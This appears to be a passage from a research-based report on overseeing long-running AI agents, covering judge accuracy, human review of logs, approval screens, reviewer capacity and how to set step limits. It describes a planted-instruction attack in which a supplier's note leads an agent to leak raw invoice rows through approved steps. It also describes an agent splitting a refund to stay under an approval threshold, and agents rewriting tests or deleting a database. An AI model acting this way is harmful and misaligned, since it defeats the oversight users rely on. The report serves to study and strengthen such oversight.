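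The results differ when pairs are grouped by turns instead of tokens. Language-model judges chose correctly in 60% of the pairs with one to five turns, 72% of those with 16 to 20, and 66% of those with 31 or more. The accuracy of models trained to output a single score fell from 65% to 52% between the last two groups. The tasks also differ between groups, since many of the shortest pairs are ones in which the agent should not have used a tool at all. Still, language-model judges seem to have more trouble with large amounts of text than with many turns. Trimming tool output might therefore help such a judge more than capping steps would.

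Some of the judges' mistakes suggest how a long run can mislead them. Judges often failed to penalise a safety violation at the end of a run if many harmless turns came before it. They rewarded unnecessary tool calls, apparently taking them for effort. When a call failed, some gave credit for any retry, even an identical one. Wang and colleagues don't give counts for these mistakes. If they are common, an agent stuck in a loop could look diligent to an automated judge.

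### People checking an agent's answer

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small experiments with human reviewers, all of whom worked at a large technology company. They reviewed runs of Magentic-UI, whose agent operates a web browser. The agent's actions are listed, with summaries and screenshots, beside a view of the page.

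In the first experiment, 12 people ran three tasks at the same time. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Another saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it". Participants described the lists of actions as long and repetitive, and some found it hard to follow the agent's work again after looking away.

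The second experiment tested three kinds of summaries of finished runs, again with 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A cited summary linked each claim in the answer to a screenshot. A specification listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. Participants could open the full log with all three.

| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers recognised | Average time |
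|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each design had its own three tasks, so harder tasks could explain some of the difference. The participants' reasons are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked sensible. A flowchart easily gives that impression, because a plan can be reasonable even when the agent has carried out a step badly. But people using the specification sometimes lost track of what the agent had done and opened the full log more often.

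For the third experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that linked the specification to the log, so that clicking a requirement led to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new people each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary log. Half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary log and 77% with the new interface, a difference of two judgements out of 48.

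Judging by the published averages, this small gain of two correct judgements came from participants no longer rejecting answers that were right. They recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. They found errors faster, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271, but they were more confident when they missed one, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

One possible reason is that the new interface put a green tick beside each requirement marked as met in the agent's own log. The researchers added the ticks by hand and followed the log even where it was wrong. An automated summary could contain the same errors, and a person who trusts the tick has no reason to read further.

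None of these experiments compared long runs with short ones, but they suggest that recording more of a run does not by itself make the fault easier to find. People missed about half of the wrong answers even when they had a complete record and several minutes to read it. The logs of the 95 failed runs also often contained evidence against the error.

### Harmless steps that add up

An approval prompt usually shows one action, but the harm may come from several actions together. Suppose the toaster shop requires a person's approval for any refund above $100. An agent that splits a $250 refund into payments of $90, $90 and $70 never triggers the rule. A threshold below $70 would trigger a prompt for each payment, but a reviewer who saw each one without the others could still approve all three.

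*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives a subtler example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, and the request doesn't show what the file contains. A reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the request with the earlier copying step and the user's original instruction.

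In a test of four approval screens, 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media each used one screen to make 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
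| Also the user's instructions and a log in order of time | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around their combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

For the invoice request, the reviewer read on the last screen that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The screen highlighted the two earlier events that supported this. It did not label the request a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare it with the instructions.

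Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, which also more than doubled the time they took per decision. Organising the facts may have helped further, but this is uncertain. Participants approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the reorganised screen. Adjusted for differences between people and scenarios, the estimated reduction was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

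The longest workflows in the experiment had 12 steps. On those, people approved 20 of 60 unsafe requests with the log and 13 of 60 with the new screen. But when a violation depended on a link across several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with each. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a chain of several files. These groups are small and overlap, so the lack of improvement on these violations could be chance, but such violations become a bigger problem as runs get longer.

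Violations would also be much rarer in ordinary work than in the experiment. If 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and error rates stayed the same, reviewers using the best screen would refuse about 8 of the unsafe requests and about 140 legitimate ones. In practice they would probably approve more requests, both unsafe and legitimate, because people who rarely see violations tend to stop looking for them.

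The same researchers tested software that does the connecting itself. It records what the agent does, and whenever the agent writes a file, it also records the origins of everything the agent used to make that file. Before a consequential action, the software compares those origins with the user's instructions and blocks the action if it finds a violation or if its records are incomplete. In 120 runs containing an attack, the software reduced the number in which the agent carried out an unsafe action from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent completed 4 fewer of the 120 harmless tasks.

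A further test used 80 violations that only the history could reveal. The full software detected 69 of them, but it detected only 16 without its record of what earlier steps had accumulated. This is the most direct evidence that checking each action separately misses violations that arise from several actions combined.

The agents in these tests could take at most 15 actions, so the results provide little evidence about long runs. The cautious rule about origins might cause more false alarms as a run goes on. If an agent reads a restricted file early and uses it in a summary, every later file built from that summary counts as restricted, even if none of the restricted content remains. When the software had records of only part of what the agent did, blocking every uncertain case also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 77%.

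Monitoring of action sequences is already in use outside experiments. In a July 2026 post on long-horizon models, OpenAI reported that it had restored limited access with this kind of monitoring.

### How much a reviewer can handle

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that frequent prompts cause approval fatigue, in which users approve everything without reading or switch the prompts off. They studied 290 public reports of coding agents that destroyed, damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. Public reports can't establish how common approval fatigue is, since people rarely write about a careless approval that did no harm.

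Their account also explains why reading prompts carefully may not be enough. A prompt might ask permission to run a standard command that builds a program. If one of the program's components contains malicious code, the same command can read the user's private keys. The command looks the same either way, so the prompt doesn't show the person what effects they are approving.

Long sessions can weaken oversight before any prompt appears. When a session outgrows the model's input, the software shortens the history, and an instruction such as "do not delete anything" may be lost. Zhong and colleagues found that lost instructions were a cause in 28 of the 290 reports. A more obedient model wouldn't help, because the instruction is no longer in its input. The software could prevent this by storing the user's restrictions separately and adding them back each time it shortens the history.

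*Oversight Has a Capacity* treats the reviewer's attention as a limited resource. Its fatigue results come from a model rather than observations of reviewers, so they can show how overload might develop but not how many approvals it takes to begin.

Review time is easier to estimate. Suppose an agent takes 300 steps and the software flags one in five for approval. At 30 seconds each, a reasonable assumption given the decision times in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the 60 requests take 30 minutes to review. The review would take about 39 minutes with the full log and about 16 with the shortest description, but reviewers given the shortest description approved more than half of the unsafe requests.

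Even a careful reviewer approves some unsafe requests, and the more unsafe requests there are, the more likely it is that at least one gets through. Suppose three of the 60 requests are unsafe. If the reviewer approves each with a probability of 24%, the rate for the best screen, at least one gets through 56% of the time. At 55%, the rate for the shortest description, at least one gets through 91% of the time. These figures assume that the three decisions are independent. A reviewer who gets tired would do worse on the later requests.

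Agents also have to wait when the reviewer is busy with other requests. Suppose one person handles requests from many agents. The requests arrive at random, and reviews vary in length but average 30 seconds. The standard formula for such a queue gives an average wait of 30 seconds if the reviewer is busy half the time, and 4.5 minutes if the reviewer is busy 90% of the time. A run with 60 approvals would spend half an hour waiting in the first case and four and a half hours in the second. This delay creates pressure to approve faster or to flag less.

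### Caps based on the reviewer's time

A company can work backwards from the time its reviewers have. If T is the reviewing time available per run, f the share of steps that need approval and t the time per approval, the longest run that a person can cover is

N = T / (f × t)

For example, a reviewer who can concentrate for four hours a day and has 20 runs to cover has 12 minutes, or 720 seconds, for each. If the rules flag one step in five and each flagged step takes 30 seconds to review, the longest run the reviewer can cover is 720 / (0.2 × 30) = 120 steps. If better rules flagged only one step in twenty, the limit would be 480 steps.

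A limit set with this formula is better justified than most defaults. The formula also shows that the reviewer's workload depends on more than the number of steps. A script that refunds 400 toaster buyers could need one approval, and a person might check the names and amounts in a few minutes. Approving the same refunds one at a time, at 30 seconds each, would take more than three hours. Grouping similar actions saves the reviewer far more time than shortening the run, provided the approval screen shows their total effect.

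Another way to reduce interruptions is to hold back the agent's changes until the work is finished. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps the agent's changes separate from the user's files until the user accepts them. The agent can inspect the effects of each command and undo them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, 99% of the time, with fewer interruptions for the user.

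Holding changes back works for files, but a shop can't take back a payment once it reaches the customer's bank, and nobody can make a leaked password secret again. Holding changes back also postpones review, so after 300 steps the user may face a large set of changes at once. The experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues give little reason to expect people to find one bad change among many good ones.

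### Length as a trigger for review

A run's length can trigger a review instead of ending the run. One system described in October 2026 reviews a run after 10 tool calls or 5 minutes by default. Such a threshold can be much lower than a step limit because an unnecessary review takes only the time of the review, while stopping a sound run may waste all its work.

In the renamed-account case from TheAgentCompany, a review after ten actions would have come too late to prevent the renaming but early enough to reverse it before the agent sent its misdirected message. But one early review wouldn't be enough in general, because in the customer service and coding runs that Qi and colleagues labelled, the fatal error often came in the middle or later, after the agent had gathered information.

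If a person reviewed a run every ten tool calls, a run with 300 calls would need 30 reviews. At two minutes each, they would take an hour, twice as long as the 60 approvals in the earlier example. An automated judge could do these reviews and pass doubtful cases to a person. It would miss some errors, but it would read only a short stretch of the run at a time, and the automated judges in both benchmarks did better with less text.

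A judge that reads a run in short stretches can miss a problem that spans more than one of them. If the agent copies the invoice rows at step 4 and asks to send the file at step 15, a judge that reads steps 11 to 20 sees only a permitted file going to an approved recipient. Each review therefore needs the user's original instructions and a running record of what the agent has created, changed and sent, including where the contents came from. That record grows much more slowly than the full log.

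A review triggered by a run's length also happens after the actions it covers, so it would have come too late to stop the single call that deleted PocketOS's database. Irreversible actions need approval in advance, as at FINOS's break points.

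## The same agents under tighter and looser step limits

Stopping an agent too early wastes work it would have finished, and a small change in the limit can greatly affect how often it finishes. Suppose a task needs 20 successful steps. Each attempt at a step succeeds 90% of the time, and the agent notices every failed attempt and can repeat it without harm. With a limit of 20 attempts, the agent finishes only if it never fails, which happens 12% of the time. With a limit of 22, it finishes 62% of the time, and with 25, it finishes 97% of the time.

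These figures come from the binomial formula. The agent finishes within L attempts if at least 20 of them succeed, so its chance of finishing is the sum, for every k from 20 to L, of

C(L, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(L − k)

where C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the L attempts succeed. With 22 attempts, the chance of exactly 20 successes is 28%, of 21 it is 24%, and of 22 it is 10%, which add up to 62%. The average run would need 20 / 0.9 = 22.2 attempts, so a limit close to the average stops more than a third of the runs that would have finished.

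When the agent doesn't notice an error, however, it moves on as if the step had succeeded. Suppose it notices only half of its failures. It then accepts 95% of its attempts, and only 90 of every 95 accepted are correct, so the chance that all 20 accepted steps are correct is (0.90 / 0.95)²⁰ = 34%. Loosening the limit cannot raise the success rate above that.

| Limit | Notices every failure | Notices nine in ten | Notices half |
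|---|---|---|---|
| 20 attempts | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 22 attempts | 62% | 55% | 31% |
| 25 attempts | 97% | 78% | 34% |
| 30 attempts | over 99.9% | 80% | 34% |

In every column, success rises steeply at first and then levels off. The agent's ability to notice its mistakes determines where it levels off.

### What a few extra steps are worth

Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EpiBench*, found a similar pattern in agents that answer linked questions about research papers. Their test has 102 episodes, mostly of four to six questions each, and an episode counts as a success only if every answer is right. Raising the limit for each question from 5 to 10 tool calls increased the tested models' success rate, and far fewer failures came from reaching the limit. Raising it from 10 to 15 made little or no difference. An agent that reached the limit could still give one final answer from what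 it had found, so a tight limit probably did less harm here than in software that only returns an error.

The levelling-off after 10 tool calls is partly due to the test normally allowing no tools on the last and hardest question in an episode, so a higher limit can't directly help with that question. GPT-5.2 answered 88% of the earlier questions correctly but only 59% of the last ones. When Dong and colleagues allowed tools on the last question, success rose substantially. This qualifies their conclusion that more tool calls would not fix the remaining failures.

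*EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the limit against the shortest possible solution, which is a more useful baseline. Its agents did chores in a simulated home, choosing each action from a list that included detours and impossible moves. The harder tasks needed at least 12 steps. Some agents had no experience of simpler chores, some had a summary they had written after doing two of them, and some had the full record of both. The table shows the results for the Hermes agent with the model Qwen3.8-Flash.

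| Steps allowed beyond the shortest path | No experience | Written summary | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 7% | 15% |
| 3 | 8% | 33% | 44% |

Success continued to rise in all three groups up to six extra steps, the most that Huang and colleagues allowed.

The binomial formula predicts a much larger gain. If an agent gets through 12 steps without a mistake 15% of the time, its success rate per step is about 85%. With three spare steps, and if each mistake wastes only one step, it should finish 83% of the time, but the agents with the full record finished only 44% of the time. One likely reason is that a wrong move uses more than one step, since an agent that walks to the wrong cupboard also has to walk back. If every mistake takes two steps, three spare steps cover only one mistake, and the predicted success rate falls to 41%. For agents with a written summary, the formula predicts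 65% if a mistake takes one step and 24% if it takes two, and the actual rate was 33%. Differences in difficulty between tasks could also explain some of the gap. Still, when developers decide how many spare steps to allow, they should count the steps needed to undo a mistake as well as the mistake itself.

### Training that needs a generous limit

Some training makes an agent more dependent on spare steps. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that led to success more likely. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared small models before and after such training in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* They tested the models at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the full turn limit. A turn is one action and the response to it. They told each model its limit and how many turns remained.

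The clearest example is their programming task, in which the model submits a program, sees which tests it fails, and can revise and resubmit it, up to 10 submissions in total. One correct submission is enough, so a tight limit doesn't make any task impossible. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B solved a problem in at least one of eight runs, which is an easier standard to meet than success in a single run.

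| Share of the full limit | Before training | Trained at the full limit | Trained at varied limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 43% | 32% | 46% |
| 50% | 52% | 55% | 60% |
| 75% | 55% | 61% | 65% |
| 100% | 57% | 67% | 67% |

Ordinary training raised the model's success on the programming task by about ten points at the full step limit but lowered it by about eleven at a quarter of that limit. It also lowered success at the tightest limit on the other three tasks, which were navigating a grid, calling tools and querying a database. Two other training methods lowered success at the tightest limit only on the programming and database tasks.

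To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put a smaller model in the same situations before and after training. The trained version chose the better action in 47% of programming situations and 43% of grid situations. When the researchers introduced an error first, it chose the better action in 67% and 66%. Starting from those errors, it finished 39% of the programming tasks, compared with 23% before training. The training had mainly taught the model to recover from errors, and a tight limit leaves few steps for that.

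The last column of the table shows a remedy. Zhu and colleagues varied the limit during training, from a tenth of the full allowance to all of it, and gave no reward for runs that did not finish within the limit. This prevented the loss at tight limits and kept the gain at the full limit. The models have only 4 or 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to leading models. Still, they show that it is risky to choose a model by its score under a generous limit and then run it under a tight one.

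### Rerunning, cutting and telling

Researchers can study a limit by running the agent again under each limit, cutting recorded runs at different points, or telling the agent its limit before it starts. These methods can give different results for the same agent.

Rerunning the agents under each limit is the most direct test, because it includes whatever the software does when an agent reaches the limit, such as asking for a final answer. It is also expensive, and chance differences between runs can hide a small effect unless the researchers repeat each task many times.

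Cutting off recorded runs at a lower step limit takes almost no extra computation. Wei, Ying and colleagues (2026) used this method in *OfficeTown* on 406 office tasks, such as reconciling accounts or designing a part. They let each agent take up to 48 turns, counting each model response as one turn even if it contained several tool calls. To estimate the score under a lower limit, they kept the final score of every run that ended within that limit and gave the others zero. The table shows the limit at which each model's average score reached 40 out of 100.

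| Model | Turns needed for an average of 40 | Average at 48 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 16 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 68 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 22 | 64 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 24 | 62 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42 | 40 |

By this count, DeepSeek V4-Flash would lose about a third of its score under a 24-turn limit. A score of 40 is nearly all of Kimi K2.5's final score but less than half of Astra's, which helps explain why Kimi K2.5 looks extremely slow.

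The method probably exaggerates the loss from a tight limit. A report that is nearly complete at turn 24 gets no credit if the agent finishes it at turn 25, although real software might keep the draft. The estimated score can't fall as the limit rises, because each run keeps its final score once it has ended. The method therefore can't show whether longer runs make results worse, for example by giving an agent time to spoil a good draft. It also can't show what would happen beyond 48 turns.

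If an agent isn't told its limit, its first ten steps should be the same, apart from chance, whether the limit is 10 or 100. Cutting a recorded run short then gives the same result as rerunning it with the lower limit, as long as the software scores unfinished work the same way. An agent told it has ten steps may plan differently from the start. It could skip a search that is unlikely to help, or it could skip a check. In the refund workflow, an agent told to finish in four steps might pay the customer without looking up the order. It would complete more requests than an agent that the software cut off, but some of those refunds would be wrong.

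Raising the limit may have no effect if the agent isn't told what the limit is. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that a standard agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro made an average of 13.8 searches with a budget of 30 tool calls and 14.2 with a budget of 100. The paper attributes this to the agent stopping once it had a plausible answer, however much budget remained. Agents that took their budget into account adapted their searches to it and performed better. Zhu and colleagues reran their agents and also told them the limit, so their results combine the effects of both.

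Any such comparison also has to vary a limit that actually stops the run. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) lowered the max_step parameter of the coding agent OpenHands from 120 to 80. Despite its name, this parameter controls when the software summarises older parts of a long history, and the run continues afterwards. In simulations, the change saved about half a cent per step, and the researchers found no harm to users' experience. This is useful evidence about managing an agent's memory, but it doesn't show what happens when runs are stopped sooner.

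### Setting a limit from successful runs

To choose a step limit, a developer first needs data from runs under a limit so loose that few successful runs come near it. Suppose a company has 1,000 such runs from a bug-fixing agent with a limit of 100 steps, and that 800 succeed, 100 end within 20 steps with a wrong fix, and 100 get stuck and continue until the limit stops them.

| Limit | Successful runs finished | Runs still going | Extra steps compared with the row above | Extra steps per extra success |
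|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 400 | – | – |
| 30 | 700 | 200 | 3,000 | 15 |
| 40 | 770 | 130 | 1,650 | 24 |
| 60 | 795 | 105 | 2,350 | 94 |
| 100 | 800 | 100 | 4,100 | 820 |

The extra steps include those of the stuck runs, and the calculation assumes that runs ending between two limits do so halfway between them on average. If V is the value of a completed task and c the cost of a step, raising the limit is worthwhile when

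extra successes × V > extra steps × c

At 5 cents a step, each extra success costs about $1.20 when the limit goes from 30 to 40, $4.70 from 40 to 60, and $41 from 60 to 100. The company should choose a limit of 60 if a fixed bug is worth $10, or 40 if it is worth $3. The cost of a step should also include any review it needs and the harm it might do, which can matter far more than the price of a model call.

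A limit based on the typical run would be much too tight. More than half of the successful runs finish within 20 steps, but a limit of 20 would cut off the other 300 of the 800. The average length of all runs is also a poor guide, because the stuck runs push it up, and they push it up more under a looser limit.

With fewer recorded runs, there is a simple way to estimate what a limit will cost. Suppose a developer sets it at the length of the longest of n successful runs. If future tasks resemble the recorded ones, the next successful run is equally likely to rank anywhere among the n + 1 lengths, so its chance of being the longest, and therefore of exceeding the limit, is at most

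1 / (n + 1)

This is 5% after 19 successful runs and 1% after 99. It applies only if the recording limit was loose enough not to cut off longer runs that would have succeeded. If several successful runs finished just below that limit, the developer should raise it and record more runs.

If there are no records yet, the 20-step calculation gives a starting point. A limit of 25 leaves room for five failures, which is enough 97% of the time. If each failure takes three steps (the failed attempt, finding the cause and undoing the damage), five failures need 15 extra steps, so the limit should be 35.

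### Extending a run that is making progress

A fixed step limit stops both stuck runs and slow runs that would have succeeded. In the bug-fixing example, 130 runs are still going at step 40, and 30 of them would eventually succeed. Letting all 130 continue up to step 100 would take 6,450 more steps, or 215 per extra success.

Suppose the software instead extends a run only if more of the original tests pass than ten steps earlier. If this check correctly identifies 80% of the runs that would succeed and 80% of the stuck ones, it extends 24 runs that would succeed and 20 stuck ones. Continuing those to step 100 would take about 1,560 steps, or 65 per extra success. The company would gain 24 of the 30 possible successes with about a quarter of the steps. Repeating the check every ten steps would probably save more steps, because few stuck runs would keep passing it.

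The evidence of progress has to match the task. For bug fixes, it can be tests that now pass, as long as the agent can't delete or rewrite them. For a list of refunds, it can be the number of customers the agent has paid correctly. An agent's own report is weaker evidence, although even that would have shown no progress in the renamed-account run. The first check should not come too early, because sound work may show no measurable progress for a while, such as when an agent reads files for 20 steps before it finds a bug.

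Agents can also forecast how much budget they will need. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading agents by having them estimate, at each step, the least and the most budget they would still need, and raise an alert if they were unlikely to finish. More capable agents were not reliably better at this, and the correlation between ability and budget awareness was only about 0.35. Lin and colleagues report that training can improve these forecasts and that the forecasts can guide decisions during a run. A forecast could therefore prompt a check, but on its own it is poor grounds for an extension.

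Extensions still need a final limit, since an agent could make small improvements indefinitely. That limit can be well above the first one because few runs will reach it.

### When the model changes

A limit that suits one model can be wrong for its replacement. In EpiBench, GPT-5.2 used 1.3 times the minimum number of tool calls on the episodes it got right, GPT-5 Mini used 2.3 times, and Grok 4.1 used 3.1 times. At those rates, an episode that needs at least 12 calls would take the three models about 16, 28 and 37 calls, respectively. The comparison is rough because each model succeeded on different episodes, but a limit of 20 calls would still suit GPT-5.2 better than Grok 4.1.

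Improving a model doesn't always shorten its runs. Wei and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on their simulated office work and tested it on 79 tasks from GDPval, a separate test of professional work. Training raised its final score from 66 to 74, but it then needed more turns to reach a score of 50. If the step limit stayed the same, an upgrade like this could make the model look worse.

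The software around the model also affects its score. On the same OfficeTown tasks, DeepSeek V4-Flash scored 62 with the researchers' own software, 49 with a program called Pi and 41 with one called OpenCode. Each program had its own prompts and tools, so a turn in one was not necessarily equivalent to a turn in another.

A developer should therefore record a new set of runs under a loose limit after changing the model, the prompts or the tools. They should also do this when they start telling the agent its limit, because the agent's instructions in the old runs didn't include the limit. If an upgrade might let the agent do more damage per step, the developer can first record these runs in a test environment without access to real payments or data.
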